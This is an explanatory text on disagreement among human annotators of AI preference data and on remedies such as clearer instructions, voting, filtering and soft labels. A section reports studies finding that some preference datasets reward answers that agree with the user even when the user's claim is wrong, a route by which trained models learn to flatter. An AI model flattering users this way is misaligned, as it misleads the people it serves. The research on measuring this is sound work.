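One user told a chatbot to "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One answer was a first-person description of a robust, scalable server. The other showed the server's command prompt and asked what to do next. An annotator who thinks the user wanted a playful monologue will prefer the first, and one who thinks the user wanted to practise typing commands will prefer the second.

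The example comes from *Diverging Preferences*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024). (This is not the Zhang who led Community Alignment.) The paper examines contested pairs in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset whose annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. Prompts with more than one valid reading contributed to the disagreement in 20% of the contested pairs from MultiPref and 22% of those from HelpSteer2.

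Instructions can be unclear too, especially when they list several aims without ranking them. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. Under the instructions, answers should be accurate, refer the user to experts and avoid causing anxiety. An annotator who puts accuracy first may prefer an answer that mentions depression, diabetes and brain tumours, while one who puts avoiding anxiety first may prefer advice to relax and get more sleep. Because the developer has left annotators to choose between these aims, their disagreement will look like a difference in values until the instructions rank the aims. Buyl and colleagues examined two datasets of safety judgments and concluded that annotators had too much freedom to make such choices and often made them arbitrarily.

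Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. Three students compared pairs of answers for RMB, with no option to call a tie. They agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time on which was less harmful. Harmlessness may be easier to judge because annotators can often see whether an answer gives dangerous instructions, while helpfulness combines accuracy, detail, clarity and other qualities. Zhou and colleagues also gave the students a list of features that a good answer to each prompt might have, and asked them to choose the five most important. Students who chose different features could reasonably prefer different answers. However, the two figures come from different prompts, so the harmlessness pairs may simply have been easier.

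Annotators don't always agree about harmlessness either. In 20% of the contested MultiPref pairs, they disagreed partly over two different ways of refusing a request. One user asked why Latinos are privileged. The first answer said that Latinos, like all people, can experience both privilege and oppression, and the second apologised and rejected the premise. Annotators who agree that the premise is offensive can still disagree about how to respond to it.

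The students in the study by Dsouza and Kovatchev mostly disagreed about different items when scoring answers than when choosing between them. Only about a quarter of the items on which they strongly disagreed when scoring also divided them strongly when choosing, compared with about a ninth expected by chance. This suggests that particular prompts or pairs weren't the main problem, because those should divide annotators however the question is put. But with only two students per item, a truly divisive item can easily go to two people who happen to agree, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is.

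### Differences of taste and values

*Diverging Preferences* examines pairs where annotators chose different answers, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. The remaining pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and listed the likely causes of disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to about 160%.

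| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems and stories | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits on what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
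| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors and broken text | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53. The percentages are rough because the researchers read at most 150 pairs from each dataset, so sampling error alone could move a figure such as 44% by eight points in either direction.

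Values can divide people even on everyday questions. In the five-country survey by Zhang and colleagues, two dimensions of values (secular or traditional, and self-expression or security) divided people within each country but explained little of the variation between countries. Hiring annotators from more countries therefore doesn't guarantee a wider range of these values, and a team from a single country can still differ on them.

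Chance could explain some of the survey's spread of scores, though. A participant's score on each dimension was the average of the answers they chose, from 0 at one end of the scale to 1 at the other, with a balanced answer counting as 0.5. Each person saw about seven prompts per dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided. If people picked at random from the three curated answers, their scores would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so nearly a third of them would score below 0.35 or above 0.65. A better test of lasting values is whether people who choose traditional answers to half of the prompts also choose them for the other half.

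For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and encouraged them to discuss values and controversies with 21 language models. Before the conversations, participants rated how much different qualities mattered to them in a model. They broadly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They agreed less about whether a model should share their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. People can therefore agree that accuracy matters and still want different answers to a moral question.

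PRISM has few shared items because its participants wrote their own prompts. Some happened to ask the same question, including seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed when the question was the same, but the groups who shared a question were small.

They also calculated that people in the representative US sample would choose the most popular model 45% of the time if they saw its answer beside those of three random others, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the preference for other models' answers must reflect taste. But every model answers some prompts better than others, so even people with identical tastes would not always choose the same one.

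### Mistakes and carelessness

Annotators also disagree when one of them misses an error. In one HelpSteer2 example, a user asked for an algorithm to solve a number theory problem, and an answer recommended the sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers but doesn't solve that problem. An annotator who doesn't know the subject may reward the answer for its confident explanation. Two annotators may also both notice the error but disagree about how serious it is, which is a difference in standards rather than a mistake.

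Response times can reveal carelessness. In the Korean study, annotators averaged about two and a half minutes per answer. Large disagreements often came from people who gave several answers the same score after a brief look, or who took more than 1,000 seconds. Son and colleagues suggest that these people were negligent or had lost concentration. A very long time could also mean that the annotator was checking facts, so time alone isn't a good reason to discard a judgment.

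For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues used attention tests with one relevant answer and three absurd ones. If the prompt asked for a school science essay, the other answers might be a text about booking a cruise, a recipe and a joke. They also checked samples of annotators' explanations for copied text and signs of AI use. They removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed such checks. The attention tests catch people who aren't reading at all, but someone who skims will easily spot the essay and may still miss a factual error in a plausible answer.

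### Shortcuts that everyone takes

Individual carelessness lowers agreement between annotators, but a shortcut they all share raises it. Suppose careful annotators each find the better answer in 80% of pairs, independently of one another. Any two of them then agree on 68% of pairs. If they all take the shortcut of choosing the longer answer on half of the pairs, and the longer answer is better 60% of the time, they agree on all of those pairs. Overall agreement rises to 84%, while accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

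Agreement measures reliability, which is how consistently annotators give the same verdict. It doesn't measure validity, which is whether the verdict reflects what the developer wants to measure. A developer who looks only at agreement would think that judging by length had improved the data. The reward model would probably seem better too, because length is easy to learn and the model would predict annotators' choices more accurately.

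In the summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their best model's summaries to human-written ones, partly because the model's were longer. Adjusting for length lowered the preference by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of the model's advantage over one trained only on demonstrations. Only part of this effect was bias, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

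Annotators can favour long answers on average and still disagree about length because their tastes differ. If 65% of people prefer the more detailed of two answers, a reward model will learn to favour detail, while the other 35% will keep disagreeing with the majority.

Formatting has a smaller effect in PRISM. Kirk and colleagues told the models to keep answers within 50 words, which limited the influence of length. People still gave higher scores to answers that were longer, contained lists or ended with a question, and lower scores to answers with line breaks, refusals and phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Together these features explained only 6% of the variation in scores. A confident tone could also sway annotators, but none of these studies measured it.

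Another possible shortcut is to reward answers that agree with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in three datasets. An AI grader rated each answer on a seven-point scale from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The researchers then counted how often the preferred answer in a pair was the one that agreed more with the user.

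| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Share more agreeable, excluding equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Community Alignment's annotators showed little preference for agreeable answers, partly because most pairs were equally agreeable and gave them fewer chances to show one. Even with those pairs excluded, the preference is much weaker than in the other two datasets, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the published figures.

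Annotators can be right to prefer agreement, because a good answer to a correct claim will usually agree with it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore separated the pairs by whether the user's claim was valid. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and +3.4 in Anthropic's dialogues, but −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena's voters were rewarding agreement even when the user was wrong.

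The annotators' roles may explain some of the difference. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages and may enjoy being told they are right. Community Alignment's annotators also judged answers to many prompts written by a language model, and were asked to follow their personal opinions. The datasets also differ in their prompts and completions, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Three of the researchers had worked on Community Alignment, though the result held with two other AI graders.

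### Is disagreement noise or information?

Standard reward models give each completion a single score and treat disagreement among annotators as random error around that score. Averaging more judgments will reveal the correct order if the disagreement is random, but if annotators have stable preferences that differ, it will hide a real difference between them.

*Diverging Preferences* argues that most disagreement between annotators is informative rather than noise. It reports that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. But the researchers excluded pairs where nobody had a clear preference, which are the most likely to contain noise. They also inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reason will usually find one. The researchers'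 list of causes also had no category for an annotator who wasn't paying attention.

The number of contested pairs also doesn't show whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because they make mistakes. Four people judged each MultiPref pair. If all four had the same tastes and each independently made a mistake 10% of the time, at least one would dissent on 34% of pairs, not far below the 39% that the researchers counted as contested.

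Better evidence comes from pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. These made up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref (about 28% of contested pairs) and 15% in HelpSteer2 (about 63% of contested pairs). People who see no real difference between two answers are unlikely to have strong and opposite preferences, though such preferences could also arise when some annotators miss an error.

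Stiennon and colleagues report that researchers agreed on 65% to 80% of pairs of summaries without discussion, depending on the difficulty, and about 95% of the time after discussing them. Most of their disagreements therefore came from oversights or from standards they were willing to change. However, they were colleagues who shared an idea of a good summary, and some may have deferred to others. Strangers discussing religion would be less likely to reach agreement.

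Repeat judgments allow a more direct test. Suppose each annotator has a firm preference on every pair but sometimes slips at random. If two people agree at rate a, and each repeats their own choices at rate r, then the rate A at which their firm preferences agree is given by

2A − 1 = (2a − 1) / (2r − 1)

If annotators agree with each other on 73% of comparisons, about the same rate as in InstructGPT, the source of the other 27% depends on how often annotators repeat their own choices. If they repeat only 73% of them, their firm preferences always match and all the disagreement comes from slips. If they repeat 85%, their firm preferences match on 83% of comparisons, so firm differences account for 17 of the 27 percentage points of disagreement and slips for the other ten. If they repeat every choice, all 27 points are firm differences.

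The experts who judged Chinese paintings disagreed on 31% of pairs. The formula implies firm disagreement on 17% to 28% of pairs, depending on which expert's consistency one uses, so lasting differences caused between half and nine tenths of their disagreement. The participants who compared chatbot answers that used remembered information repeated only 68% of their choices, so noise could account for much more of their disagreement. The main cause of disagreement varies by task. Noise probably dominates when people with a common standard compare similar answers, and lasting differences matter more when the answers differ in style or values.

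Developers shouldn't necessarily preserve a difference between annotators, even if it lasts. Tess will rank C above B every time if she believes that hot water removes wine, or if she values any attempt at an answer over a lecture. A repeat test can't distinguish these two reasons, but evidence about hot water would change her ranking only in the first case.

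## What to do about disagreement

Tess would also move the hot wash to last if the instructions required annotators to rank any answer that would ruin the shirt below all the others. Rewriting the instructions is usually the first remedy to try, because a developer does it once and the new instructions apply to every later judgment.

### Clearer instructions and discussion

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) measured the effect of rewriting the instructions they gave to experts. They were building a test set for models that judge answers about images, and had three experts judge each pair of answers, at $250 an hour. In pilot rounds, some experts objected to points that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. They therefore told the experts to concentrate on major errors, including major omissions, such as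 a caption that reads only "this is a photo of a person", which may be true but leaves out nearly everything.

All three experts agreed 61% of the time on whether an answer was correct before the changes, and 75% after. Average agreement between pairs of experts therefore rose from 74% to 83%, since one of the three pairs still agrees when the vote is 2–1. On which answer was better, the "rate of non-disagreement" rose from 63% to 75%. This probably means that no two experts preferred opposite answers, with ties not counted as disagreement. Three people choosing at random between two answers and a tie would avoid opposite preferences 56% of the time, so the original 63% was only 7 points above chance.

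Neither figure measures accuracy. Annotators can disagree less simply by calling more ties. If they are told to ignore small errors, they will stop disagreeing about those but won't get better at spotting large ones. The developer may want small errors ignored, but a reward model trained on such judgments will learn little about them.

Discussion brought agreement among the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation study to about 95%, but some of them may have deferred to others. If a labeller drops a preference only because two colleagues disagree, agreement rises but the data lose a real preference. The study had no outside standard that could separate deference from better judgment. A developer can create one by planting known errors in some answers and recording everyone's choices before and after discussion. If discussion improves judgment, people should move towards the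 right answer even when most of them started with the wrong one.

Discussing every disagreement takes a lot of time. At the illustrative times used earlier, one person needs 267 minutes to judge 100 pairs. If two people judge them all and spend three minutes discussing each of the 27 on which they differ, they work 695 minutes in total. It makes more sense to discuss a sample and add what the team learns to the instructions.

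### Three votes or three prompts?

Voting can correct slips that clear instructions don't prevent. In the summarisation project, taking the majority of three votes raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, about one percentage point less than expected if annotators made mistakes independently. The shortfall may be due to chance, or annotators may share some mistakes, which voting can't correct.

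The five-point gain probably understates the benefit, because researchers make mistakes too. If everyone's mistakes were independent, accuracy rose from 83% to 91%.

Three votes on one pair cost as much as one vote on each of three pairs, but they provide less information. A label that is right 84% of the time carries 0.37 bits of information about which answer is better. If three annotators are each right with probability p and make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 93% when p is 84%. The majority label then carries 0.64 bits, or 0.71 if the dataset records whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1. Single labels on three different pairs carry 1.10 bits in total and cover three prompts instead of one. Most projects have therefore labelled each pair once, though the InstructGPT paper noted that repeats would have shown where annotators differ.

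Repeated votes are easier to justify in a test set, where a wrong label penalises a model that is right. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on one randomly chosen vote of the four for each MultiPref pair and tested against the majority. The extra cost can be small. Liu and colleagues estimate that each of their annotated pairs cost between $0.10 and $0.70, so two more votes on each of 2,000 test pairs would cost $400 to $2,800.

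A developer can also ask for the third vote only when the first two differ. This gives the same majority as always collecting three votes, but with 73% agreement it takes an average of 2.27. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to ranking whole models. Its method keeps a running measure of the evidence that each of two models is better and stops when either measure passes a threshold (20 for a 5% risk of error). It also chooses prompts on which people are likely to have a clear preference. The method produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the full evaluation budget.

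The saving would be much smaller for individual completions, because two completions have only the votes on that one pair, while two models can be compared on thousands of prompts. Each vote can at most double the evidence, so reaching 20 takes at least five votes, even if they are unanimous.

### Repeats when people really differ

Votes from different people show which answer more of them choose, but not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose seven in ten people prefer A to D by one point on the Bradley–Terry scale, so they choose A 73% of the time. The other three prefer D by three points and choose it 95% of the time. If each person votes once, A wins 53% of the votes. But the average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, which favours D, and asking more people to vote once won't reveal this.

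Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study how often the same person must judge the same pair before a developer can recover the order by average strength of preference. If someone chooses A with probability p, the gap between A and D for that person is

log [p / (1 − p)] = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ] / k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

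Here pᵏ is the probability of choosing A k times in a row, so a single vote lets the developer estimate only the first term, and each repeat adds one more. In the example, the sum of the first seven terms still favours A on average, but adding the eighth makes it favour D.

More repeats are needed when the average scores are close. If the smallest difference between them is Δ, estimating each person's gap and averaging the estimates can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao give methods for which this number grows only with log(1/Δ), and prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case. One of their methods draws the number of repeats at random, so that most people answer only once or twice. In simulations with differences as small as 0.002, it used 1 to 2.24 comparisons on average.

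The theory assumes that each repeat is independent, but annotators may remember their first choice and make it again, which would look like a strong preference. The target is also debatable, because it allows a few people's strong preferences to outweigh many people's mild ones, and Aiyer and Shao take no position on whether it should. For most developers, asking annotators once to rate how strong their preference is would be cheaper, although people use rating scales differently.

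### Merging several rankings

When several people rank the same completions, the developer has to combine their rankings before training on a single order. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023), in *OpenAssistant Conversations*, used a variant of a voting method called ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Suppose three volunteers rank the wine stain answers like this:

| Volunteer | Ranking |
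|---|---|
| Ana | A, D, B, C |
| Ben | D, B, A, C |
| Chloe | B, A, D, C |

The method first counts how many volunteers support each preference. All three put A, D and B above C. Two put A above D, two put D above B, and two put B above A, so the majority preferences form a loop even though no volunteer's ranking contains one.

The program then adds preferences to the merged order, starting with the best supported, and skips any that would complete a loop. It begins with the three unanimous preferences, which put C last. If it next adds A over D and D over B, it must skip B over A, and the result is A, D, B, C. But all three preferences in the loop have the same support. Taking them in a different order would give Ben's ranking or Chloe's, so the result depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

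With fewer than seven rankings, at least two of the three preferences in such a loop always tie for weakest, because each ranking can support at most two of them and n rankings therefore provide at most 2n votes. With seven, the support can be 5, 5 and 4, so the method can drop the preference with 4 votes as the weakest.

The Borda count, which gives a completion one point for each completion ranked below it, doesn't settle the matter either, since A, D and B each get six points and C gets none. For a small group, it is more honest to record A, D and B as tied above C, as the Cheems project did with its loops. The choice of method matters more with many judgments. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) found that a method combining Borda points with counts of head-to-head wins gave better rankings than random pairs when the budget was practically unlimited. On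 a tight budget, choosing informative pairs, as in a Swiss chess tournament, worked better.

### Estimating who is reliable

Ranked pairs gives careless and careful annotators equal influence. The alternative is to estimate each annotator's reliability and weight their votes by it. If mistakes are independent, the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability p is log[p/(1 − p)]. An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so the first outweighs five annotators like the second.

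This is difficult to apply to preferences. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that the usual quality checks need a true label for each item, which preference data lack, and that annotators' preferences really differ. A system that measures reliability by agreement with the majority would give Omar less weight for liking short answers.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate attentiveness without true labels. A chatbot sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. If one answer always comes from a stronger model, attentive users should choose that model's answers more often than users who click at random. Cai and Li assume that a user chooses the stronger model with probability

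1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

where μ is how often a fully attentive person would choose it and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 74% and a user chooses the stronger model 62% of the time, η is 0.5. With only 50 choices from that user, the standard error is about 0.29, so the estimate is rough. Cai and Li improve it by also estimating how attentiveness varies across all users.

They tested the method by training one language model on all users' choices and another on the choices of the 80% of users with the highest estimates. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

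| Attentive users choose the stronger model | All users | Top 80% by estimate | Users selected by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of the time | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% of the time | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% of the time | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method can't identify careless users when the two models are equally good, so filtering achieves nothing. If one model is much better than the other, careless users are easy to identify, but the resulting pairs contrast good answers with poor ones and teach the model being trained less.

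The users were simulated. Attentive choices came from a reward model and the rest from coin tosses, so everyone who paid attention had the same preferences. A careful real user who prefers the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and filtering would remove that preference.

### When filtering helps

Filtering out low-confidence judgments didn't help in the summarisation project, and neither did filtering out weaker annotators. *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) reports that excluding one annotator slightly reduced accuracy when labelling emotions in text.

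Later studies with other kinds of data have found benefits. Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in *Clean First, Align Later*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, then scored its answers with a reward model that wasn't used in the cleaning. The best method removed a pair if most of six public reward models disagreed with its label. The table compares removing these pairs with reversing their labels.

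| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, on safety | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |
| UltraFeedback, labelled by AI | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |

Removing suspect pairs worked better than reversing their labels because many of them had poor prompts, which is a worse problem than a wrong label. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspect pairs from HelpSteer2 and found many such prompts, including plain greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions that supplied no product data. Neither answer to such a prompt may be worth learning from.

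The benefit depended on the dataset. Across five base models, removing the suspect pairs raised the average score every time for Anthropic's dialogues and the safety data, but in only five of ten cases for the other two datasets. Some results are hard to explain, perhaps because training runs vary a lot. On the safety data, for example, removing only the pairs that all six reward models rejected reduced the score to 3.27, although this discards fewer pairs than the majority rule. Reward models did both the cleaning and the scoring, so part of the improvement could reflect biases they share, although GPT-4o, as a second judge, also generally favoured the cleaned versions.

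In *Are You Sure?*, Devine (2024) filtered prompts by how consistently GPT-4 ranked their answers. GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts five times, with the answers shuffled each time. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first all five times. Devine measured the agreement between the five rankings for each prompt with Kendall's W, then trained models on the best and worst answers to the prompts with the highest agreement.

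| Prompts used | Average score out of 10, six languages |
|---|---|
| All | 7.71 |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 |

A randomly chosen half of the data did worse than the most consistent half in every language, so the improvement didn't come from using less data. But the differences are small, and a version of GPT-4 also graded the results. An AI judge can affordably rank each prompt's completions five times, but paying people to do so would cost as much as having them rank five times as many prompts once.

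These results are consistent with those of Stiennon and colleagues, whose trained annotators did better than chance even on the hardest pairs. Cai and Li's careless users chose at random, and many of Yeh and Li's suspect pairs had bad prompts. The studies also measured different things. Stiennon and colleagues tested how well a reward model predicted human choices, while the later researchers measured how AI judges rated a language model's answers. Devine's method used only the best and worst answers, so it depended heavily on those two being identified correctly.

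A developer can also keep doubtful labels and correct for them in training. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a preference to which the model assigns 95% probability should appear in only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of labels, and the developer can adjust the loss to allow for this. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tested several such corrections after deliberately flipping labels. With one of them, the reward model explained 71% of the variation in the true scores on PKU-SafeRLHF, up from 64%. Real mistakes are less random than deliberate flips, and such corrections won't remove a bias that annotators share.

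### Keeping the disagreement

When people differ for good reasons, the developer may want the reward model to learn that they differ. The simplest method is a soft label, which records the share of votes for each answer. Suppose three of four annotators prefer A to D. A majority label records a plain win for A, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart. With a soft label of 0.75, the loss is

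−0.75 log σ(gap) − 0.25 log σ(−gap)

which is lowest when the gap is log 3, or 1.1. The votes can also set the margin in the loss described earlier, with a larger margin for 4–0 than for 3–1.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compared soft labels with majority labels for finding arguments that leave a premise unstated. Annotators disagreed most about the implicit cases. The model found 71% of these when trained with soft labels and 61% with majority labels. The training objective also changed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the disagreement. The task also involved classifying texts rather than ranking completions.

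Datasets with one label per pair also preserve some disagreement. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) explains that training on soft labels and training on the label of one randomly chosen annotator have the same objective on average, but the random labels make updates noisier where people disagree. A reward model can therefore learn from many single labels how divided people are about a quality such as detail, but these labels can't show which pairs are contested.

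Finding the contested pairs takes several votes per pair, because a few people can agree by chance. If people are evenly divided on a pair, three of them will all agree 25% of the time, and five will all agree 6% of the time. Tests that count only the majority label as right also have to change. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) points out that if 62% of people choose one label, a model that correctly gives it a probability of 62% looks underconfident on such a test.

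A reward model trained on soft labels still gives each answer a single score, so an answer that everyone finds mediocre can score the same as one that half the annotators love and half hate. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models that output an average and a variance for each answer. The variance identified answers that divided annotators, which single-score models failed to do. Developers could use the variance to find prompts where the chatbot should ask what the user wants.

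Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group of annotators with similar preferences, but each group needs enough data. InstructGPT's 33,207 training prompts average about 830 per annotator, far below the 5,000 judgments that even a simple style task needed in the 2019 experiments. A few large groups are more realistic. It is better to group annotators who repeatedly agree with each other than to group them by nationality or age, since values vary widely within countries.

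Before using any of these methods to keep a disagreement, the developer needs to check that it survives clear instructions and the relevant facts.

### Matching remedies to symptoms

| What the shared items show | What to try |
|---|---|
| Annotators' reasons describe different tasks | Rewrite the instructions or the prompt, then collect new judgments |
| One person overlooks an error that others notice | Discuss the pair and provide tools for checking facts |
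| Votes split evenly, and people change their minds when asked again | Allow ties and spend the budget on other prompts |
| One person disagrees with everyone and can't repeat their own choices | Retrain them, and discard their work only if it is close to random |
| The same people side together and repeat their choices | Keep every vote, and use soft labels or a model for each group |
| Several people's rankings form a loop | Record a tie or collect more rankings |
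| Nearly everyone agrees, and always on the longer answer | Test annotators on pairs with known answers, because more votes won't help |
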